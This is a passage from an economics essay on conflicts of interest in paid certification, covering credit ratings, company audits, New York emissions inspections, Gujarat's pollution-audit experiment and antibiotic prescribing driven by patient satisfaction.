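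Cole and Cooley, in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, argue that regulation has probably distorted ratings more than the fees issuers pay. In their model, charging issuers works well if the agency can be made to disclose what it finds, and charging investors works well if nobody can read the rating for free. Reputation keeps ratings sound under both systems. They think the problem is that regulators have built ratings into their rules. Banks and insurers need less capital to cover highly rated securities, and many pension funds and money market funds can buy only investment-grade ones. A fund manager under such a rule needs the grade whether or not she believes it, so her doubts no longer reduce what the issuer gains from a high rating.

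There is some evidence that official status matters in this way. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Kisgen and Strahan of Dominion, a smaller agency that won official recognition in the United States in 2003. The study found that recognition changed the effect of Dominion's ratings on bond yields only where those ratings had consequences under the rules.

Rules can make an undeserved grade valuable, but the agency still needs a reason to supply it, and the fee is one. Regulation also can't easily explain why S&P's ratings rose compared with Moody's after S&P's switch in 1974. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began to recognise agencies officially in 1975, but it recognised both agencies, so that can't be the reason.

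### The growth of Fitch

Until the 1990s Moody's and S&P shared most of the American ratings market. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly through mergers. In the typical industry it supplied fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, though its share varied a lot between industries. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to study how competition affected the other two.

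They found that where Fitch gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became a weaker guide to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one of their estimates, where Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

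Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, since Moody's and S&P were rating nearly all of these bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn suspect that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects. A corporate bond may last 10 or 20 years, so a careless rating can go unnoticed for a long time, and an agency that expects to earn less in the meantime has less reason to be careful.

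Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so the results could have another explanation, such as Fitch doing best where defaults were hard to predict. But Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch did best. They also got similar results using a forecast of Fitch's share based only on its position in 1995. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), however, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries.

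Results from other markets are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn mention a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after a second agency arrived, and another in which competition had good effects among stock analysts. Investors pay for the analysts' work, if indirectly, and soon find out whether a short-term forecast was right. Competition seems more likely to help under those conditions than when the company being rated pays and it takes ten years to learn whether the rating was right.

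### Which investors allow for inflation

Investors who know about the conflict of interest can charge for it. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (2025), Herpfer and Maturana studied company loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's credit rating falls. A rating agency that downgrades one of these borrowers therefore raises its own client's interest costs. For instance, under the terms of a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a cut in its rating from A to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year.

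The data cover 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. The average chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was about 2.6%. It was about one-fourth lower when a downgrade would have cost the client about 12 basis points more than usual. The effect was stronger for clients likely to be more profitable for the agency, and when the agency's rating set the interest rate.

To check whether borrowers had been hiding bad news from the agencies, Herpfer and Maturana looked at oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, when everyone could see the bad news. The agencies downgraded some of these companies, but mostly those for which a downgrade cost little. This pattern was absent from loans whose interest rate depended on accounting figures, where a downgrade cost the borrower nothing.

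The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged an interest margin about 6% higher when the agencies had more reason to delay a downgrade, so borrowers paid in advance for part of what they stood to gain from the delay. But the banks were also more likely to sell these loans, and they sold them sooner. A year after a loan began, the extra return that investors demanded for holding it had shrunk significantly. Mutual funds and other later buyers apparently demanded less compensation for the conflict of interest than the banks had, so they were more exposed to the loss.

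Sceptical investors therefore protect mainly themselves. In the model, they avoid the inflated bond and trusting investors buy it. In the loan market, the banks took a higher margin and then passed many of the loans on. Scepticism protects everyone only if enough investors share it to make inflated ratings unprofitable. It can also hurt honest issuers, because investors who know that some ratings are too high, but not which ones, will discount them all.

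Legal penalties had no visible effect on these loans. S&P and Moody's both settled with the US Department of Justice over their ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their commitment to the quality of their ratings, but Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies went on sparing their clients as before. The test was short, however, because S&P settled in early 2015 and Moody's not until January 2017, after the data end.

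### Company audits

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly represent its finances. As with ratings, an honest company gains from paying an auditor whom outsiders believe, since that makes it easier to raise money. But outsiders learn less from an audit opinion than from a bond rating. Nearly every large listed company receives a clean opinion, whereas a rating places the issuer on a scale of about twenty steps. Investors who distrust an auditor can value all of its clients lower, but they can't tell which ones it has treated leniently.

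Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using a web of partnerships to hide its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen was earning roughly $9 billion a year worldwide, so under the rating model it had far more to lose than to gain by pleasing Enron. After Enron's collapse, Andersen's clients left, a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and it gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

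Bolton and colleagues mention Andersen's downfall as an example of how severely an adviser of this kind can suffer for its failures. Yet that risk didn't keep the Enron audit honest. One likely reason is that the partners who handled Enron had much more to gain from keeping it happy than the firm as a whole did. They were risking the firm's reputation, much as a manager spends the owners' money.

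In July 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must choose the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The act also stops auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to step down from that role after five years. It set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

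The act changed many things at once for almost every listed company, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. Giving the choice of auditor to independent directors should reduce management's influence. The effect may be smaller where the chief executive dominates the board, since Chacon and colleagues found that such boards were less strict with pay consultants.

The case for banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit was uncertain from the start. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson's *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam's *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002) found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client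 might fail.

The evidence for inspections is better. Inspectors can read an auditor's working papers, which investors never see, and check whether the work supports the opinion. Some foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation.

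Inspections may also have driven out some of the weakest firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, report that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the act. These firms tended to be lower in quality than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. Some of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary, since an auditor who expects an inspection has a reason to be too cautious. But such caution alone would not explain why Lamoreaux also found fewer signs of manipulation in the accounts.

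## When inspections harm people who never see the certificate

A New York driver buys an emissions test because the law requires one, and the state accepts a pass from any licensed garage. A pass from a garage known to be lenient is therefore as useful to him as a pass from a strict one.

Drivers with clean cars don't seek out strict garages either, because they would get the same certificate from a lenient one. Issuers of good bonds, by contrast, do reward strictness when they pay for a rating agency that investors trust. A garage gains nothing from a reputation for honesty, while a reputation for leniency attracts drivers who are worried about failing.

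### Why competition rewards leniency

New York fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't undercut each other and have to compete on other things. Some drivers may care about a short wait, but most care more about whether their car passes. Bennett and colleagues found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

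The garage could lose much more than the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and repair shops typically keep about half of that revenue as gross margin. If the garage expected to do all of that work, an 11% smaller chance of keeping the customer would cost it about $120 a year.

Garages are also tempted to fail cars, because failing them creates repair work. But the $450 exemption limits how much the driver has to pay for repairs, and at the same margin, $450 of work earns the garage a one-time profit of about $225. The driver may also take the failed car to another garage, especially if one is nearby, so a strict garage loses more customers where it has more competitors.

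Competition normally helps customers because drivers leave garages that are slow or expensive. In emissions inspections, drivers who want a pass also leave garages that fail dirty cars. The people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage, so their preferences have no effect on which garages get the business.

### Twenty-eight million tests

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 New York facilities from 2007 to 2010. In each test, the inspector read the results from the car's computer, which monitors the engine and emissions controls. A car fails if its engine warning light is on or if too many of the computer's self-checks are incomplete.

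A mechanic can cheat by erasing the stored fault codes. This turns off the warning light but also resets the car's self-checks, which finish again only after some driving. If enough of them finish before the light comes back on, the car can pass with the fault still there. Mechanics can still test a clean car in place of the faulty one, though it now has to be the same make and model. Inspectors in Atlanta passed 1,400 faulty cars this way in five months.

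The researchers couldn't see which individual passes were fraudulent, so they compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). They adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year of the test.

About 93% of cars passed. Each additional competitor was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate, or about nine more passes in every 10,000 tests. Since only about 7% of cars failed, that is equivalent to turning about one fail in 80 into a pass. The first competitor appeared to matter about three times as much as this average, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth competitor.

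The effect differed between kinds of cars and garages:

| Group | Change in pass rate per extra nearby garage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | About zero |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | No significant change |
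| Garages that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence of cheating. The rules let a car from 2000 or earlier take the test with two incomplete self-checks but allow a newer car only one, which makes it harder to pass a faulty newer car by erasing its codes. In a University of California experiment, half of the faulty cars could pass after a reset if the rules allowed two incomplete checks. Allowing only one halved the opportunity for fraud. In New York, competition raised pass rates only for the older cars. Newer cars fail less often, so there is less room for leniency, but that alone should shrink the effect, not eliminate it.

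This also suggests that a stricter test could be a cheap remedy, because it seems to have removed the effect of competition even though drivers still chose and paid the garage. Some garages may still have cheated on newer cars, but having more competitors nearby did not make garages pass more of these cars.

New garages have a strong reason to be lenient, because about 40% of them closed within a year and they couldn't attract customers with a low introductory price. But where they had no competitors nearby, their pass rate was about one percentage point lower than that of established garages. Their pass rate rose faster with competition than the established garages' rate, but overtook it only where there were about five competitors.

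Luxury-car owners were less likely than others to switch garages when they had alternatives nearby, so garages had less reason to please them.

The fleet comparison is harder to interpret. Cities, universities and utilities ran 442 facilities that tested only their own vehicles and had no customers to lose. If mechanics in areas with many garages passed more cars because they learned tricks from each other, fleet facilities there should have passed more too. They didn't, which supports the competition explanation. But their pass rates fell as the number of nearby garages rose, which competition can't explain. Perhaps fleet vehicles in cities get heavier wear. If so, location may also affect ordinary cars in ways that the researchers' controls missed.

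Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. A garage with no competitors might also be too busy to help a car pass, though erasing codes takes little time.

If competition is the cause, it produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The paper suggests that these passes could add as much pollution as a million more cars, but this assumes that each wrongly passed car was among the dirtiest 1% on the road. Since 7% of cars fail, most failing cars can't be that dirty.

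The state punishes fraud. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of inspection stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Fewer than one garage in 50 received either penalty, so a lenient garage had a good chance of keeping its licence.

### Pollution audits that nobody believed

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could also choose who inspected them. In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The next year the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants, had too few staff to inspect them all itself.

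A plant hired an audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the plant and the board.

The court had included safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could also decertify auditors who filed false reports.

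These rules did not produce honest audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants that reported a payment had paid 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

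Plants, auditors and officials told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants bought them anyway, because without one they risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity. Manufacturers eventually asked the High Court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board never did anything with them. The court refused in 2010 and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

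### Changing the auditors' incentives

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for the new system, which covered the audits for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The new system had five elements:

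- **Random assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment:** The auditor's money came from a fund that the researchers had raised, so the plant could not withhold it.
- **A fixed fee:** Auditors earned 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, whatever they reported. This was enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
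- **Back-checks:** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only:** The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Duflo and colleagues designed these elements to support one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have benefited from a reputation for leniency even with a fixed fee. If nobody had repeated the measurements, an assigned auditor could have invented the readings and kept the fee, or taken a bribe from the plant. If the fee had not covered the cost of the work, even an honest auditor would have struggled to do it.

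An auditor with ten plants would lose 175,000 rupees in bonus pay by dropping from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter, so plants would have had to offer larger bribes to make false reports worth the risk. But the scoring formula averaged the differences between the auditors' readings and the back-checks, so a reading that was too high could partly cancel out one that was too low.

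Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked readings at some of the plants under the old system. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the board. They could then compare how truthful auditors were under the two systems.

### False readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates (fine solid and liquid particles) in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

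The back-checks did not find the cluster of readings just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if the cluster had an innocent explanation, such as plants spending only as much on pollution control as they needed to comply. The old system also rewarded auditors for laziness, not only for pleasing clients. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and an auditor trying to please a client has no reason to hide an excellent result, so some of the auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

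Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed the plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The improvement can't have come from better auditors joining the new system. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system than when the plant had hired the firm itself.

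### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

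The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report.

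The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think these readings were genuine, because the plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

The reform also did little to stop plants from avoiding audits altogether, which the worst polluters had the most reason to do. Each year about three in ten plants under the new system submitted no report, much the same as before the experiment.

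Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures "far from definitive", partly because they had to assume how much harm the pollution did and could count only part of what plants spent to reduce it.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The Gujarat experiment tested all the changes together, with a sample too small to test each one separately, so it can't isolate the effect of ending plants' payments to their auditors. Under the new system, auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, couldn't be dismissed by the plant, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 was a more direct test of whether it matters who pays.

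The timing is some evidence that the bonus for accuracy led auditors to report more pollution. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no similar rise under the old system. But auditors had also just seen how accurate their first-year readings were, which may have made them more careful. The bonus can't explain all of the improvement, because auditors under the new system were reporting higher pollution than those under the old one even before it began.

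There is also tentative evidence that back-checks work even when the plant still hires the auditor. After the colleges began checking plants under the old system, audit firms whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at those plants, presumably because the firms realised that someone might check them there too.

Higher pay on its own probably did less. Audit firms that worked under both systems earned more under the new one but continued to file false reports under the old one. An auditor who expects no checks can keep a larger fee and still file a false report. The higher fee may still have helped by covering the cost of real measurements and giving auditors more to lose if the board removed them.

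The experiment doesn't show whether it matters more who pays the auditor or who chooses them, but the New York tests suggest that who chooses matters more. A New York garage receives the same fee whether the car passes or fails, but it has a reason to pass the car because the driver can go elsewhere next year. Paying the garage from public funds wouldn't change that. If the driver paid the same fee but the state chose the garage, passing the car would no longer bring the garage more tests, though a garage that also sells repairs might still want to please the driver. Some states avoid the problem by testing cars themselves.

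### What became of the reform

Gujarat adopted part of the new system. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, the board's leaders approved random assignment, predetermined fees and back-checks in 2012. These changes did not include pay for accuracy. The High Court had ordered the original audits, so the board needed its permission to change them, and the new rules began only in January 2015.

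J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors to plants across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose the auditor. Plants again pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they can no longer use the money to bargain with the auditor.

Back-checks fared worse. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the press release announcing the reform, said auditors' work would be double-checked. But 3ie found that as of 2019 officials were checking the written reports, and nobody was repeating the measurements at the plants. Checking reports is a poor way to catch a plausible invented number. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible.

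Gujarat therefore adopted a weaker version than the experiment tested. Plants can't choose a lenient auditor, but an assigned auditor who invents readings or accepts a bribe is less likely to be caught. We can't tell from the experiment's results how much of the improvement would remain without back-checks.

The state has since put more emphasis on devices that continuously send particulate readings to the regulator. Many plants now have them, which leaves an auditor less to report. In Surat, J-PAL's researchers used these devices to test a market in pollution permits, and plants in the market cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with other plants. Both groups had the devices, so this result shows the effect of the market, not of continuous measurement.

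Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the Gujarat reform, but by 2019 neither state had adopted one, and their plants still certified their own compliance. Gujarat had the unusual advantage of an existing court order and group of private auditors, while the other states would have had to create a system from scratch.

India's national government introduced private environmental auditors in 2025. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that under the new rules the government can assign an auditor or the company can hire one. Auditors cannot have other financial ties to the companies they audit, but the rules don't address the conflict created by the audit fee. They leave payment to any guidelines the government may issue later. A new agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance, but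 the state pollution boards still have to act on what the auditors find. In March 2025, nearly half of those boards' posts were vacant.

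## When pleasing a patient harms the patient and others

A patient who gets an antibiotic for a cold shares the harm with other people, unlike a driver who buys a lenient emissions test and loses little by it, or a company that buys bad strategic advice and bears most of the loss itself. Colds are mostly viral and antibiotics act only on bacteria, so the patient usually gains nothing medically and risks side effects such as severe diarrhoea. Antibiotics also harm others by helping resistant bacteria to spread.

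*Health Care Competition and Antibiotic Use in Taiwan* (Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale, 2015) explains how this happens. (This is a different Bennett from the one who studied New York's garages.) Antibiotics promote mutations that make bacteria resistant, and help resistant bacteria compete for nutrients. People then pass these bacteria on through everyday contact. Patients who later catch a resistant infection may need stronger drugs or even surgery. They had no part in the original prescription and can't trace their infection back to it.

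### Why informing the patient is only part of the answer

The informed-payer test is easy to apply when the patient certainly has a virus. The drug can't help him, so even a small risk of side effects is a reason to refuse it, and telling him this should be enough to persuade him.

Doctors often can't be certain that an infection is bacterial without further tests. Suppose an antibiotic is worth $200 to a patient whose infection is bacterial and nothing to other patients. Side effects cost the patient $10 on average, and each course costs other people $15 through resistance (these figures are invented).

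- If the chance of a bacterial infection is below 5%, the drug is worth less than $10 to the patient, and he would refuse it if he knew the odds.
- If the chance is between 5% and 12.5%, he still wants the drug, although it does more harm than good overall.
- If the chance is above 12.5%, the prescription is worth its full cost.

A patient who wrongly thinks the chance is 50% will want the drug in all three cases. A doctor who tells him it is really 2% will change his mind. If she tells him it is 10%, he will still expect to come out $10 ahead, even though he and everyone else together lose $5.

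Patients also have trouble learning from experience whether a drug helped. Most colds clear up without treatment, so a patient who took an antibiotic may credit it for his recovery and ask for it again next winter.

Jia and Ma (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance, Drug Prices, and Entry*, model patients who ignore resistance. Competition between drug makers lowers prices, which increases both antibiotic use and resistance. Competing health plans do somewhat better because they restrict their members' antibiotic use. In the version published in 2026, Jia and Ma find that, in theory, a single drug maker would take the whole cost of resistance into account but would also charge a high price. Few people would choose a monopoly as the remedy.

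### Do patients reward the prescription?

Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction*, studied patients' ratings of 8,437 visits for respiratory infections on an American telemedicine service, where patients consult doctors remotely. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 66% of the visits. A paediatrician not involved in the study estimated that this was about twice the appropriate rate, according to KETR's *Patients Give Doctors High Marks For Prescribing Antibiotics For Common Sniffles* (2018). Getting an antibiotic was more strongly linked to patients' satisfaction than any other factor.

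Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, repeated the analysis at a company that trains its clinicians to avoid needless antibiotics and to explain why. They used 47,695 rated video visits from 2021 and 2022 for bronchitis or upper respiratory infections, with no other diagnosis that might call for an antibiotic. Only 15% of these patients got one. The last column below is an average calculated from the published counts.

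| What the patient received | Five stars, Martinez and colleagues | Five stars, Kambam and colleagues | One star, Kambam and colleagues | Average stars, Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% | 2.4% | 4.83 |
| Another drug | 86% | 95.6% | 0.4% | 4.93 |
| An antibiotic | 90% | 97.7% | 0.1% | 4.97 |

Kambam and colleagues doubt that such small differences matter, because nearly everyone gave five stars. But Martinez's team noted that patients on its platform often distinguished between doctors with 4.7 and 4.9 stars. On the newer figures, a doctor who never prescribed anything would average 0.14 stars less than one who always prescribed antibiotics, not far below that 0.2-star gap.

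Most of the gap disappears if the patient gets another drug, such as a nasal spray or cough medicine. Patients seem to want a sign that the doctor has taken them seriously, and an antibiotic is only one way to give it. Cough medicine may also be partly for show, but it doesn't breed resistant bacteria.

Neither study shows that the antibiotic caused the better rating. Doctors didn't prescribe at random, and patients with worse symptoms may have been more likely to get an antibiotic and more grateful for help. In the newer study, 30% of visits had no rating. Patients also rated the visit immediately afterward, before they could know whether the drug would upset their stomach.

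There is similar evidence from general practice. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review, reports that patients were less satisfied with practices that prescribed few antibiotics. In England, responses from nearly a million patients to a 2012 national survey can be compared with prescribing at 7,800 general practices. The volume of antibiotics a practice prescribed predicted overall satisfaction better than any of 12 other prescribing measures. A practice that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics would be expected to score only 0.5% to 1% lower on satisfaction, but it would fall three to six percentile points in the national ranking because practices' scores were so close together.

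These are averages for whole practices, so they can't show that the dissatisfied patients were the ones who went without antibiotics. Only 36% of the people sent the survey replied. Still, many doctors say they feel pressure to prescribe antibiotics. When the organisers of the Longitude Prize, a British science prize, surveyed general practitioners, 45% said they had prescribed antibiotics for a viral infection knowing they wouldn't work, and 44% said they had done so to get a patient to leave the room.

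### Doctors who guess wrong

Some studies found that antibiotics made little or no difference to satisfaction. In *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, American veterans with upper respiratory infections scored their visits at 67.7 points if they got an antibiotic and 66.9 if they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Veterans who had expected an antibiotic scored their visits 4.4 points lower than those who hadn't.

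Doctors may also be bad at telling which patients want antibiotics. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* covers patients with a cough in several countries. The odds of a prescription were about 12 times as high when the clinician thought the patient wanted antibiotics, but only about twice as high when the patient expected or hoped for them. Patients who asked for antibiotics were no more likely to get them. Going without an antibiotic reduced satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for one, and clinicians' guesses about who was satisfied were barely better than chance.

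Some needless prescriptions therefore please nobody. A doctor could avoid these without lowering her ratings by asking what the patient is worried about, and she may raise her ratings if she explains herself well. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports that paediatricians on a telemedicine service prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors treating children, yet were more likely to get five stars. When the patient is a child, the parent gives the rating and the child has the side effects, so even the harm to the patient doesn't fall on the person the doctor is trying to please.

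### Clinics that compete for patients

Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale studied Taiwan's public health insurance from 1997 to 2005. The insurance paid private clinics and hospitals fixed fees, and patients at the time paid less than $5 a visit, so clinics, much like New York's garages, couldn't win patients by charging less. Using the insurance claims of 200,000 people, which covered about 21.5 million visits, the researchers compared townships where a few providers dominated with townships where many competed.

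Moving from a fairly concentrated market to a fairly competitive one was associated with a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the share of visits that ended with an antibiotic, or 6.6% more antibiotic use. This compares markets at the 75th and 25th percentiles of concentration, a difference of roughly two hospitals and 49 clinics. Differences in population density, patients' ages and death rates explained little of this rise.

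When the same patient visited providers in different townships within three months, the link with competition was about as strong as before. It was less than half as strong when the same doctor worked in different townships, perhaps because doctors who prescribe freely tend to work where competition is greater. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it was less than a fifth as strong, though doctors who want to prescribe can choose a diagnosis that justifies the prescription. The result also depends on how markets are defined. With Taiwan's 25 counties as markets instead of its townships, half of the eight estimates could have been due to chance.

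The risk of losing patients could explain the pattern. Among patients of doctors who saw many respiratory infections, those who got an antibiotic were 14 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to see the same doctor at their next visit. Among other doctors' patients, those who got an antibiotic were two points less likely to do so, possibly because they were sicker and needed a referral.

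*Antibiotic Regulation and Physician Ownership* (2023), a working paper on more than 10 million Taiwanese visits for viral infections, found instead that patients who got antibiotics were less likely to return. Doctors who owned the practice or sold the drugs themselves were more likely to prescribe antibiotics, and doses rose with the profit margin. If that is right, many of these prescriptions are overtreatment for profit rather than to please patients, and better-informed patients would refuse them. Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale thought drug profits mattered less, because prescription drugs brought in under 20% of outpatient revenue.

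American evidence agrees with theirs but is less detailed. One Health Trust (2015) found more antibiotic prescriptions where there were more doctors' offices per head. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) compared remote visits by 27,686 children with respiratory infections. Children who saw a primary care practice were less likely to get antibiotics than those who used a commercial telemedicine company. A practice that already knows the family may have less to fear from disappointing them once, but it may also know more about the child.

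The size of competition's effect on resistance is very uncertain. Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale estimate that the extra use in competitive markets would raise resistance to a drug by around five percentage points after 30 years. They assume that resistance develops in the same way for every drug and rises in proportion to use. They also give the increase in use as 6.7% in the text but 9.7% on the accompanying chart, so the estimate may be too high even if their assumptions hold.

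### What has reduced needless prescribing

The best-known trial put pressure on doctors from outside the consultation. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, first gave clinicians some training, then randomly assigned their practices to receive none, one, two or all three of these measures for 18 months:

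- **Suggested alternatives:** when a doctor ordered an antibiotic that the guidelines didn't support, the records system offered other treatments.
- **Written justification:** the doctor had to write a note explaining why the patient needed the antibiotic.
- **Peer comparison:** doctors received a ranking of themselves and their colleagues by how often they prescribed antibiotics inappropriately.

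Balbi's *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% of relevant visits with written justification and from 20% to 4% with peer comparison. But 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription* reports that it also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices that had none of the three interventions studied. Beyond that decline, written justification reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points and peer comparison by 5.2.

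Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) stresses that the two successful measures were social, while suggested alternatives had no significant effect. But prescribing fell by 16 percentage points both with suggested alternatives (from 22% to 6%) and with peer comparison, so the trial doesn't show that only peer comparison works.

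Being watched may explain much of the large fall in the comparison group. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* points out that these clinicians had volunteered, had received training and knew that researchers were watching them. In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for infections that don't need antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the study couldn't link the fall to any of the three measures.

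In February 2001, Taiwan's insurer began requiring more evidence of a bacterial infection before doctors gave antibiotics for respiratory infections, and auditing doctors who prescribed them often. Antibiotic use fell by 16% in 2002 and by another 4% by 2005. The link between competition and prescribing was 75% to 82% stronger before the reform than after it. Some of the link remained, so doctors apparently could still gain from prescribing generously. The reform applied everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected region to compare, and prescribing had already begun to fall while officials were debating the reform.

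*Investigating the mechanism of impact and differential effect of the Quality Premium* examines a scheme in England that paid local health bodies for reducing antibiotic use. A before-and-after comparison across 6,251 practices found that antibiotic prescribing per patient, adjusted for age and sex, was about 9% lower in the scheme's first year than in the year before.

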